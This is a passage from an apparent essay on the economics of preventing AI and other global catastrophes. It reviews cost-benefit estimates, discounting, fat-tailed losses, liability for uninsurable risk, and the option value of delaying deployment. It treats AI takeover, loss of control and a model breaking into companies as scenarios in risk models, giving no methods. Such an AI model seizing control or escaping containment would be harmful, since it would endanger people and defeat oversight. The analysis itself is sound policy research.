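Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on prevention, even if it gives no weight to future generations. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take their probabilities mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimates the risks over the next century at 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war.

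Together these give about a 17% chance of a global catastrophe this century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one in the next ten years. Shulman and Thornley estimate that this is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

They propose a set of measures that includes vaccine research, monitoring of waterways for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value that reduction in four steps:

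- Each American's risk of death falls by 0.055 points (0.1 × 5/9).
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves an expected 181,500 lives.
- At $7 million per statistical life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

The programme passes even with the low value of life and high discount rate they chose. If each life is valued at $11.8 million, the discount rate is 3% and the reduction is 0.5 points, which they consider a better guess, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

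The estimated 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is the weak part of the argument. On the cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even at about 0.06 points, so its costs would exceed its benefits if it were only half as effective as they claim. To defend the estimate, they ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and to judge whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This makes the claim easier to understand but isn't evidence for it.

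They have a better argument for the pandemic measures, one that doesn't require estimating the probability of an unprecedented event. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad seem to happen about once a century. Cutting the annual chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost.

No such record exists for AI, which accounts for at most $10 billion of the programme. At the same valuation, that $10 billion would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000 to break even. As with other tiny thresholds, nobody could show whether the spending meets it.

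### A share of national income

Jones asks how much of its income a country should spend to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone, and starts with a comparison to Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people limited their activity to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so similar spending might be worthwhile.

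He admits that the pandemic was short and that 4% may not have been the right amount. Another problem with the comparison is that the 0.3% measures deaths that happened despite the precautions, while their benefit was the deaths they prevented, which could have been many more or many fewer.

His main argument comes from a model. A typical person divides their income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which AI either kills everyone or stops being a threat. The person should spend more on safety until the last dollar spent on it does no more good than a dollar of consumption. The risk that remains after spending is:

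**remaining risk = unremovable risk + removable risk × e^(−effectiveness × spending)**

Because of the exponential term, each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The baseline also values a statistical life at $10 million today and gives no weight to future generations. Jones finds that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

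| Change to the baseline | Jones's optimal spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A statistical life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 |

He also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. The best amount was at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, in about two thirds of the simulations, and zero in the other third. With risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

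These results don't fit Jones's own estimate of what safety is worth. He values removing all the removable risk at 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to 158% of a year's GDP, but it removes only two thirds of that risk, a benefit worth about 40% of a year's GDP.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. Spending in the model lasts for ten years, but Jones states the value of life as 180 times *one* year's consumption rather than 18 times ten years' consumption. With that correction, the first dollar spent on safety yields only about 42 cents of benefit, so optimal spending in the baseline is zero. It also falls to zero in every other row of the table except the last, where it falls to about 5%.

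With the correction, Jones's model justifies spending 15.8% of GDP on safety if the risk is 10%, rather than 1%, and 8.3% if the risk is 5%. In a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Anyone who accepts those estimates for the coming decade can still use his model to defend spending 8% of GDP or more. But on his baseline assumptions, a 1% risk isn't enough to justify spending that much.

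### Trading extinction risk for growth

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much extinction risk would be worth accepting in return for faster growth. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similar disaster.) They imagine a planner who cares about everyone's wellbeing and must choose between two futures. In the first, people stay in charge and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the second, AI takes over the important decisions, and either everyone dies immediately or consumption grows by 30% a year.

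In the baseline, the planner should choose the second future only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. That limit depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, the planner should accept a risk of up to 45%. The baseline instead puts a ceiling on the wellbeing that consumption can provide, so people already near the ceiling have little to gain from the gamble. If extra consumption loses its value even faster than in the baseline, the limit falls to about 0.001%.

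The 0.28% tolerable risk also depends on how close people's wellbeing is to its ceiling today. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to stay alive. Setting today's consumption at about 47,000 times that minimum reproduces their results and puts people at 99.5% of the ceiling. For someone who consumes $47,000 a year, the minimum would then be $1 a year. If it were $1,000 a year, the person would be at about 85% of the ceiling, and the tolerable risk would be about 9%. I wouldn't use the 0.28% as a safety standard, because a more realistic minimum raises it more than thirtyfold.

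Growiec and Prettner also estimate what people would pay to avoid the risk if AI takes over anyway. Suppose there is a 1% chance of immediate extinction and, if that doesn't happen, a 1% chance that the AI's goals go wrong and everyone dies 50 years later. People would give up at least 10% of their consumption every year, forever, to remove both risks. For this result, they assume that every doubling of consumption is equally valuable, which they regard as conservative.

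With growth of 30% a year and a 3% discount rate, the figure is about 25%. Losing a quarter of their consumption would be a smaller sacrifice for people with that growth rate than for people today, because they would make up the loss in about a year.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. To support that conclusion, they would also need to estimate how much risk a given amount of spending would remove. People would pay the amounts in their model only to eliminate the risk completely, and the model doesn't include any way to buy that.

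### Paying more than people have

The value of a statistical life is estimated from small risks, often around 1 in 10,000, and doesn't apply to large ones. An American who consumes $56,000 a year for another 40 years will consume $2.24 million in total, so they can't pay $10 million to avoid certain death.

The table shows how much this matters for such a person. It ignores discounting and assumes that they can spread the payments over all 40 years, that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their wellbeing, and that the usual $10 million rate is right for small risks.

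| Risk of death removed | Risk × $10 million | Most the person would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $98,000 |
| 10% | $1 million | $807,000 |
| 50% | $5 million | $2.0 million |
| 100% | $10 million | $2.2 million |

The objection lowers the estimate by only about 2% for a 1% risk, but by a fifth for a 10% risk and by more than three quarters when death is certain. So the simple multiplication can still work for a disaster that would kill everyone, provided that the measure changes each person's risk by only a small amount. Shulman and Thornley's programme changes it by 0.055 percentage points, which is easily small enough. The multiplication would not work for a decision to build an AI system with a 50% chance of killing everyone.

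Extinction may also be worse than the same number of separate deaths. People who pay for a safer car expect their children, friends and country to carry on if they die. Growiec and Prettner suggest that humanity may be less willing to risk extinction than individuals are to risk their own deaths, partly because families can continue after one member dies. If so, the usual value of life is too low to apply to extinction, but nobody knows by how much.

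Health economists often use a lower value. American researchers frequently cite $50,000 as the most a treatment should cost for each extra year of healthy life. At $100,000 a year, the benefit of the catastrophe programme falls from $646 billion to $412 billion, which barely covers the cost. At $50,000, it falls to $206 billion, which is less than the programme costs. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 threshold has no principled basis and that nobody has updated it for inflation or higher incomes since the mid-1990s. They still think many of the individual measures would pass a cost-benefit test at that value.

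### Future people and discount rates

Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. Some philosophers think this would be the greatest loss, while others think people who never exist lose nothing. Shulman and Thornley avoid the dispute by showing that about 80% of the years of life their programme would save for Americans belong to people already alive. Counting only those people reduces the benefit from $646 billion to $517 billion, which is still more than the cost.

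In Jones's model the choice matters much more. He adds one future generation the size of today's population and values a newborn's life at twice the remaining life of an average American. With the units corrected, this raises the best amount to spend on a 1% risk from nothing to about 5% of GDP a year. Counting ten such generations would raise it to about 27%.

Governments that gave full weight to future generations might impose huge sacrifices on people today for tiny reductions in risk. Shulman and Thornley, who think voters would reject this, would instead count what people are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation.

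How much people would pay to prevent extinction may depend on how they are asked. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of respondents thought extinction was uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed almost everyone. The share rose to 50% when researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future lives would be much better than today's.

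Discounting matters less when the benefits come soon. Without discounting, the lives saved by the catastrophe programme would be worth $1.27 trillion. A 3% discount rate reduces that to $945 billion and a 7% rate to $646 billion, but the programme passes a cost-benefit test in all three cases.

The discount rate can determine whether extinction centuries from now is worth accepting. In Growiec and Prettner's baseline, the planner should accept the certain extinction of humanity in return for 30% growth if it comes at least 196 years after AI takes over. At their discount rate of 3%, wellbeing that far away counts for about 0.3% as much as wellbeing today. The minimum delay is 613 years at a rate of 1% and 118 years at 5%.

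I think this is a reason to distrust the discount rate, since people who die in 196 years would lose just as much as people who die today. Economists have good reasons to discount money, such as the likelihood that future people will be richer, but those reasons don't make a later death less bad. Without any discount, though, the value of humanity's future becomes infinite if humanity could survive forever, and no finite benefit could make up for losing it.

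The discount rate hardly affects how much risk of immediate extinction the same planner should tolerate. The limit is 0.22% at a rate of 1% and 0.28% at both 3% and 5%.

### Spending that might not reduce the risk

Safety spending is worth nothing if it doesn't make people safer. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) raises this objection to economic models like Jones's. The commenter notes that many people who work on AI risk accuse each other of increasing it, and would be very worried if a government suddenly spent $100 billion a year on the problem.

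Jones allows for ineffective spending, as his table shows, but he had to assume how effective the spending would be. In his baseline, the first $400 billion would reduce the risk by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum to reduce it by 0.1 points, more than 20 times as much. Their estimate includes pandemics and nuclear war, where prevention may be easier, so both estimates could be right. Most of the disagreement about whether safety spending is worth the money is about how much it reduces the risk, which no one has measured for AI.

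Some assumptions about particular kinds of spending are more optimistic. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that moves computing power from its customers to safety research during 18 months of very rapid progress. In the model, this cuts the chance of permanently losing control of AI from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51% if the danger is greater. Gan says these results depend on judgments about risk. He also notes that safety research can make AI more capable, in which case some of the spending might bring the danger closer.

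The danger may be smaller than these models assume. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticises work like Jones's for assuming that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm people, without asking whether it would have any incentive to. If someone lowered their estimate of the risk from 5% to 2.5% because of this argument, the best amount to spend in the corrected version of Jones's model would fall from 8.3% of GDP to about 0.6%.

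Some safety projects may be worth funding even when the model gives a result of zero. Jones's equation treats safety as a single product, and in his baseline the first $10 billion buys hardly more safety per dollar than the next $10 billion, but a government could start with the cheapest and most promising projects. If the best $10 billion of AI research were 20 times as effective as his baseline assumes, the first dollar would produce more than $8 of benefit, even with the units corrected and a risk of only 1%.

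## What happens to the estimate when losses have no upper bound?

Posner, Jones, and Shulman and Thornley all put a finite value on the worst outcome, so multiplying it by a small probability gave them a finite benefit. That doesn't work when there is no worst outcome, because the area under the loss exceedance curve can then be infinite.

### The tail index

A common way to describe rare, very large losses is the Pareto distribution. It has a minimum loss and a tail index, which describes how fast the probability of very large losses falls:

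**probability of a loss above some amount = (minimum loss ÷ amount)^(tail index)**

Suppose every incident of a certain kind costs at least $1 million. At a tail index of 1.5, each tenfold increase in size makes losses about 32 times rarer, so about one incident in 32,000 costs more than $1 billion. At a tail index of 0.8, each tenfold increase makes losses only about six times rarer, and one incident in 250 costs more than $1 billion.

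At a tail index of 1.5, losses become rarer faster than they grow, so each tenfold band of losses, such as $10 million to $100 million, adds less to the average than the band below it. At an index of exactly 1, every band adds the same amount, and at 0.8 each adds more than the one below. With no upper bound on losses, the bands continue forever, so the expected loss is infinite at a tail index of 1 or below.

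Nobody can set a budget with an infinite expected loss. One way round this is to choose a cap and treat any larger loss as equal to the cap. If m is the minimum loss, K is the cap and a is the tail index (other than exactly 1), then:

**expected loss = m × [1 + ((K ÷ m)^(1 − a) − 1) ÷ (1 − a)]**

| Cap on losses | Expected loss, tail index 1.5 | Expected loss, tail index 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $2.9 million | $16 million |
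| $1 trillion | $3.0 million | $75 million |
| $600 trillion (Posner's value for human extinction) | $3.0 million | $281 million |

Suppose a government could prevent one of these incidents every year for $50 million a year. If the tail index is 1.5, it should not pay, whatever cap it puts on the losses it counts. If the index is 0.8, it should not pay with a cap of $1 billion but should pay with a cap of $1 trillion. The decision then depends on the cap, which cannot be estimated from data because it concerns losses larger than any on record.

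Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, describes a test for whether a decision has this problem. For example, planners deciding how close to a fault line people may build might ban building within 100 metres if they consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year. They then repeat the calculation, including earthquakes with a 0.1% chance, then 0.01%, and so on. They can stop if the distance hardly changes, but if it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, there is no best distance. An analyst can test an AI safeguard the same way by repeatedly raising the cap tenfold.

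Data can help distinguish tail indices that are far apart. In a record of 100 incidents, the largest loss would typically be about $500 million if the index were 0.8, but only about $28 million if it were 1.5. It would be much harder to tell 0.9 from 1.1, because the margin of error with 100 incidents is about 0.1 either way. That difference matters because the expected loss is infinite at 0.9 but finite at 1.1. The record would also have to be complete, since leaving out small incidents lowers the estimated index.

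Even a complete record covers only the kinds of incident that have happened. Doctors who worry that a new drug will damage the liver already know what liver damage is and need to find out only how often the drug causes it. Carpenter and colleagues argue that, by contrast, nobody can list the possible harms of the most advanced AI. Ten years of data on deleted databases would help little in estimating the tail index for engineered pandemics.

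### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman thought the problem was more fundamental than a shortage of data on disasters. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) presents his "dismal theorem". Climate change is his main example, but the theorem applies to any catastrophe whose damage has no known limit. It combines uncertainty about the probability distribution, fat tails, and a utility function (a formula for how much wellbeing people get from what they consume) under which ruin is infinitely bad.

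Suppose the growth of consumption over the next two centuries follows a bell curve. If people knew how wide the curve was, they could ignore the most extreme outcomes because those would be so rare. But they have to estimate the width from limited observations, and they can't rule out that the true curve is much wider than their estimate.

To allow for this, they average over all the widths that fit the evidence. The result looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has fat tails, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes shrinks more slowly than exponentially. More observations make the tails thinner, but no finite number of them gets rid of the fat tails. (A fat tail doesn't always make the expected loss infinite. The Pareto distribution with an index of 1.5 has one.)

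Weitzman then needs to know how much an extra dollar is worth to people who have been through a disaster. He uses a standard formula in which its value rises as consumption falls:

**value of an extra dollar = (consumption ÷ today's consumption)^(−risk aversion)**

With risk aversion of 2, a typical figure, a person values an extra dollar four times as much when their consumption halves. At 1% of today's consumption, an extra dollar is worth 10,000 times as much as it is today, and its value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

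The theorem follows from multiplying these values by their probabilities. If consumption falls to 0.1% of today's level instead of 1%, an extra dollar becomes 100 times as valuable. The probability of such a fall is lower, but not by enough to compensate. Weitzman measures consumption on a logarithmic scale, on which the deeper fall is only 1.5 times as large. Even if the probability shrank with the tenth power of the size of the fall, the deeper fall would be only 58 times less likely. A further fall to 0.01% makes an extra dollar 100 times as valuable again and is only 18 times less likely. So the worst outcomes dominate the average, and the expected value of an extra dollar in the future is infinite. People today should then be willing to give up almost everything to provide that dollar. A higher tail index prevented an infinite expected value in the example with a minimum loss of $1 million,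 but it wouldn't here, because the scale is logarithmic.

Weitzman keeps the estimate finite by setting a floor below which consumption cannot fall. He bases the floor on something like the value of a statistical life, but for a whole civilisation. If that value is 100 times a year's consumption per person, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption, and an extra dollar at the floor is worth about 10,000 of today's dollars. If it is 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1%, and the extra dollar is worth about 1 million. He thinks the best anyone could hope for is to know the value for a civilisation to within a factor of ten.

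The floor makes the estimate finite, but the estimate then depends on where the floor is set. Weitzman accepts only one real way to avoid this, which is to have strong independent reasons to think that total damage is limited. The hospital network has such reasons, since a deletion can't cost more than $230 million, but nobody has them for an event that could end civilisation.

### Which premise to reject

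Nordhaus rejects the premise that ruin is infinitely bad. Suppose an asteroid has a tiny chance of destroying all human life, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Weitzman's utility function with no floor implies that people should pay the $10 trillion however small the chance, even far below one in a trillion. In practice, societies tolerate tiny risks when removing them would be extremely expensive.

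He also doubts that the tail is both fat and unlimited. For climate change, he uses 400,000 years of Antarctic ice data to argue that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by at most about 12°C, but there is no comparable record for AI.

Nordhaus also objects to how Weitzman averaged the upper limits from 22 climate studies, saying this is wrong unless all the studies used the same data. In his example, one study has 10 observations and another has 10,000. Averaging their upper limits gives a figure about 18 times as high as pooling the observations would. Anyone who averages the upper limits from several independent studies of AI risk could make the same mistake.

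Nordhaus then looks for fat tails in economic history, using falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than half made up 1.1% of the cases. He estimates a tail index of about 4.2 for all falls of at least 15% and about 2.4 for the most extreme ones. He concludes that the tail is too thin for the dismal theorem to apply.

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because in his own simplified version of the theorem, the expected value of an extra dollar is finite only if the tail index is higher than risk aversion. An index of 2.4 is above a risk aversion of 2, but by less than the margin of error of 0.75, and it is below a risk aversion of 3. The countries in his data could also trade with others that were doing well, which might not be possible after a global catastrophe.

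His most useful point for valuing prevention is that the theorem doesn't include any policies. The difference a policy makes to expected losses can be finite even when expected losses are infinite. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, those asteroids shouldn't affect which policy a government chooses.

In the Pareto example, the expected loss is infinite if the tail index is 0.8 and losses have no cap. A safeguard that prevents every incident costing less than $1 billion, but none of the larger ones, is then worth about $12 million per incident, averaged over incidents of all sizes. A safeguard that prevents one in ten incidents of every size has an infinite expected benefit. An analyst therefore doesn't need to cap losses to value a safeguard that is known to do nothing against the largest incidents.

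Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, accepts for the sake of argument that the tail may be fat, but rejects the idea that an extra dollar could ever be infinitely valuable. He argues that its value should become very large as people approach starvation, but remain finite.

To show what a limit does, he compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution for global warming. Both give about a 10% chance of warming by 4.5°C or more. The chance of 20°C or more is about 1 in 22,000 with the thin tail and 1 in 60 with the fat one. In his model, warming of T degrees divides consumption by 1 + T, and risk aversion is 2. The table, calculated from his formulas, shows the expected value of an extra dollar for different points at which its value stops rising.

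| Fall in consumption at which the value of an extra dollar stops rising | Expected value, thin tail | Expected value, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | $10.40 | $7.90 |
| 95% | $13 | $21 |
| 99% | $13 | $63 |
| 99.9% | $13 | $298 |
| No limit | $13 | Infinite |

In the top row, the thin-tailed distribution justifies *more* spending on prevention than the fat-tailed one. It gives a higher chance of moderately bad outcomes, such as warming of 3°C, and these matter more once the loss assigned to the worst outcomes is limited. Pindyck concludes that a government can't decide how much to spend just from knowing whether a tail is fat.

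But the table also supports Weitzman. Falls of 99% and 99.9% correspond to his two floors, and moving from the first to the second raises the fat-tailed figure almost fivefold, so someone who rejects infinite values still has to decide how bad the worst outcome is.

Antony Millner's work challenges how the theorem describes a catastrophe. His 2013 paper, cited in Martin and Pindyck's *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), discusses how to include death in measures of welfare. The theorem treats ruin as extremely low consumption, which is different from death. A model that counts deaths separately no longer has to use the value of an extra dollar to someone with almost nothing as a proxy for the value of staying alive. Martin and Pindyck estimate that if a statistical life is worth six times a person's lifetime consumption, preventing an event that kills 5% of people is worth at least as much as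 preventing a 25% fall in consumption.

If utility has a limit, expected losses are finite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works again, at least in principle. It no longer implies that governments should spend everything they have on the remotest danger. Extreme outcomes can still dominate the estimate, so leaving them out may greatly understate the benefit of prevention. Pindyck points out that even without a fat tail, a modest chance of a terrible outcome is enough to justify paying for protection, if the protection works and doesn't cost too much. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas behind his approach than to its technical details, and his critics accept one of those ideas, that extreme outcomes are important.

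### Several catastrophes at once

Even if a government puts a finite value on preventing one catastrophe, it can't decide whether to act just by comparing that value with the cost, because it faces other catastrophes too. Pindyck imagines 12 possible catastrophes, each of which society would pay 10% of GDP to avoid if it were the only one. Avoiding all 12 at that price would cost 120% of GDP.

Martin and Pindyck show that the problem arises with as few as two catastrophes. Suppose each will halve consumption at some future date unless society prevents it, so that a quarter of normal consumption remains if both happen. With risk aversion of 2, society would give up at most 40% of its consumption, now and at the later date, to prevent one catastrophe if the other still happened. It would give up at most 60% to prevent both, which is less than 80%, the sum of the separate amounts.

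Now suppose that preventing each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each one seems worth preventing, because 40% is more than 35%. But the sacrifice for the first makes society poorer, so a further sacrifice hurts more. A society that had given up 40% to prevent one catastrophe would give up at most a third of what was left to prevent the other, which is less than the 35% it would cost. The welfare scores in the model confirm this (a score closer to zero is better):

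| Catastrophes prevented | Welfare |
|---|---|
| Neither | −5.00 |
| One | −4.62 |
| Both | −4.73 |

Society should prevent one catastrophe and accept the other. Considering either catastrophe alone would also give the wrong answer, because society would then pay at most 33% to prevent it and would refuse a price of 35%. The second threat raises the value of preventing the first because the second catastrophe would leave people poorer, making each remaining dollar matter more.

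Martin and Pindyck also made rough estimates for seven real threats: a very deadly virus, climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Preventing any one of them alone would be worth more than it costs. The amounts society would pay to prevent each threat alone add up to about 46% of consumption, but preventing all seven together is worth only 34%. With risk aversion of 2, society should prevent all but climate catastrophe and earthquakes. With risk aversion of 4, it should prevent climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. A climate catastrophe is unlikely but very severe in their model, so preventing it matters more to people who strongly dislike large losses.

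They describe these estimates as speculative and don't include one for AI. Their method also requires tails that aren't too fat. With their numbers, it fails if risk aversion reaches 5, because the expected harm from a climate catastrophe then becomes infinite.

Most AI safeguards are far too small for this to matter. The hospital's safeguard doesn't change national income, and a $10 billion research programme costs about 0.03% of one year's American GDP, so analysts can value them separately. They can't do the same for spending 15.8% of GDP on AI safety, the baseline result in Jones's paper before the correction to its units. If pandemics and nuclear war each justified the same spending, the three together would take 47% of GDP.

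When a single policy would prevent several threats, Martin and Pindyck treat them as one combined threat. For example, an analyst would combine "AI misuse" and "bioterrorism" to value a rule that stopped AI systems from helping people design pathogens.

### When the developer cannot pay

A developer's legal liability is capped in practice, because it can pay for harm only until its money and insurance run out, and insurers offer limited cover. In the Pareto example with a tail index of 0.8, a developer that could pay at most $1 billion would expect to pay about $16 million per incident, while the expected harm, counted up to $1 trillion, would be $75 million. If preventing an incident cost $40 million, it would be worth it for society but not for the developer.

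Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes making developers pay for the risk of disasters whose damages they could never cover. When a smaller incident occurs, courts would charge the developer for that risk by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation for the harm.

To see how the charge could work, suppose a developer worth $50 billion releases a model without proper containment, creating a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million. The developer can pay at most $50 billion, so its expected payment is $5 million. The other $95 million of expected harm is what Weil calls uninsurable risk.

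The same decision also creates a 10% chance of a smaller incident, in which the model breaks into a few companies and does $20 million of damage. If that happens, the court orders the developer to pay $20 million in compensation and $950 million in punitive damages for the disaster it risked. The 10% chance of paying those punitive damages adds the missing $95 million to the developer's expected costs, raising them from $7 million to $102 million, which equals the total expected harm. The developer would now pay $30 million for containment that removed both dangers, which it would have refused to do before.

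The court would need to know the size and probability of a disaster that hasn't happened. If it put the loss at $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the award would rise to $9.95 billion. So a judge or jury would have to choose the cap, which the analyst could not settle with data.

The proposal also depends on smaller incidents being much more common than disasters. If the smaller incident had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the award would have to be $95 billion, more than the developer is worth. Weil accepts that his approach wouldn't work well if the people running AI companies expected few smaller incidents before a disaster.

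Another objection is that punitive damages could lead a developer to stop only the small break-ins that warn of a disaster. Suppose the developer could instead spend $30 million on a filter that stopped these break-ins but did not reduce the larger danger. The filter would save the developer $97 million in expected payments but prevent only $2 million of expected harm. The disaster would be just as likely, and small break-ins would no longer provide evidence of the danger, as the attack on Hugging Face did.

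Weil recognises this danger, so he would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. He would give a lot of weight to how closely the two are connected. The developer would pay the full charge if better containment was the best way to stop the break-ins, but if a filter was the best way, the court would add little or nothing to the compensation and the developer would gain little by buying one.

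This rule would reduce the incentive to buy cosmetic fixes. But a court would have to work out which engineering changes would have prevented which harms, and the developer would usually know more about that than the court. A developer facing a possible $950 million award would also have a strong reason to keep small incidents secret.

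## How much is it worth to avoid a step that cannot be undone?

A developer with doubts about a new AI system can release it, abandon it or wait. Waiting gives up some benefits but keeps the other two choices open, whereas withdrawing a system after release cannot undo irreversible harm. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis often leaves out the value of waiting because it compares acting now with never acting.

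Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in work published the same year, noticed that decisions about land left out the value of keeping a choice open when the person making it will know more later. Nobody can restore the original valley once it has been developed, but people who leave it alone can still build on it later. Arrow and Fisher called this missing benefit quasi-option value.

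### Deploy today or in a year?

Suppose a developer could deploy an AI system today or in a year. Deploying today brings society $5 billion in the first year and, if the system is safe, another $40 billion later. There is a 10% chance that the system is harmful, in which case society never receives the later $40 billion and suffers an irreversible loss of $100 billion. All amounts are discounted to today.

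| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Never deploy | | 0 |
| Deploy today | 5 + (90% × 40) − (10% × 100) | 31 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then deploy | (90% × 40) − (10% × 100) | 26 |
| Wait a year, learn whether the system is safe, and deploy only if it is | 90% × 40 | 36 |

Waiting and learning is worth 5 more than deploying today, but an analyst who looked only at the first two rows would recommend against waiting. The quasi-option value is the difference between the last two rows, 36 − 26 = 10, which is what the information is worth to a developer that waits. Delay has no value here without the information, since a developer that waits and learns nothing is 5 worse off than one that deploys today.

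If someone could undo the harm at a cost of 2, deploying today would be worth 5 + 36 − 0.2 = 40.8, much more than waiting.

The later 40 doesn't affect the choice between deploying today and waiting to learn, because the developer collects it either way if the system is safe. The developer should wait if:

**probability of harm × loss > benefit of deploying early**

In this example, waiting avoids an expected cost of 10 and gives up a benefit of 5. Deploying today would be better if the chance of harm were below 5%, or if undoing the harm cost less than 50. Waiting can therefore be the better choice even when the harm is reversible, as long as reversing it is expensive enough.

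### Two different option values

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck came to a similar idea from finance. In a 1994 book, they compared the chance to invest in a project to a call option, which gives its owner the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Their option value is the best result for someone who can wait and learn, minus the best result for someone who must choose now or never. For the AI system, that is 36 − 31 = 5.

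Both figures support waiting, but they measure different things. If the developer waits, it gains 10 from what it learns, while being able to wait makes it 5 better off than if it had no such choice. If a business partner charged a fee to postpone the launch, it would therefore be worth paying at most 5.

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) argued that the Dixit-Pindyck value and the quasi-option value were equivalent. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013), building on a correction by two other economists, shows that they differ and explains how to use each one. If the Dixit-Pindyck value is positive, the developer should wait. The quasi-option value, which is 10 here, needs more care because the developer must add the 26 it could get by deploying in a year without learning anything. Deploying today is right only if it is worth more than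 10 + 26 = 36 compared with never deploying. It is worth 31, so the developer should wait.

These figures are easy to mix up because *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis, favors a definition that would give 5 in this case.

Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, describes the adjustment as a tax on acting early. The tax equals the expected loss from cases where the decision-maker would later want to reverse the decision but couldn't. For the AI system it is 10, so the developer should deploy today only if the first year's benefits exceed 10. The tax is zero if nothing the decision-maker might learn would change the decision. For example, a company that would keep its spam filter whatever it learned loses no option value by installing it permanently.

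Economists have rarely measured these values for real decisions. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary valuation problems such as counting the benefits to other countries. In a small survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, respondents valued an extra year of learning at more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

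### How good does the information have to be?

Waiting is worth 36 only if a year of testing would settle whether the system is safe. If the tests caught only some harmful systems, waiting would be worth 26 plus 10 times the share they caught. Waiting would be better than deploying today only if the tests caught more than half. If they caught 40%, waiting would be worth only 30.

False alarms also reduce the value of testing. If the tests caught every harmful system but led the developer to abandon more than about 14% of safe ones, the developer would do better to deploy today.

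The answer also has to arrive soon enough to justify waiting. If it took two years and each year of delay cost 5, the delay would cost as much as the information was worth.

Waiting also gives existing AI systems more time to do harm. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats an extra period of safety research as worthwhile only if it removes more future risk than it adds during the research. For example, if models already in use have a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe each month, a 12-month pause adds about 2.4 percentage points of risk. The pause is worthwhile if the research cuts the risk from later models from 10% to 6%, but not if it cuts it only to 8%.

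How much risk a pause adds depends on where the danger comes from. Gan separates the risk that builds up each month while a model is in use from the risk of training a stronger model, which is the same however slowly the developer goes. A pause adds little risk if most of the danger comes from training, but a long pause could make matters worse if most of it comes from models in daily use.

The timing of the pause also matters, because research done early protects more of what follows. In the main scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, it is best to do the research first. Waiting until models are stronger can be better only if those models make the research more productive and early findings would have gone out of date.

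### Learning by waiting

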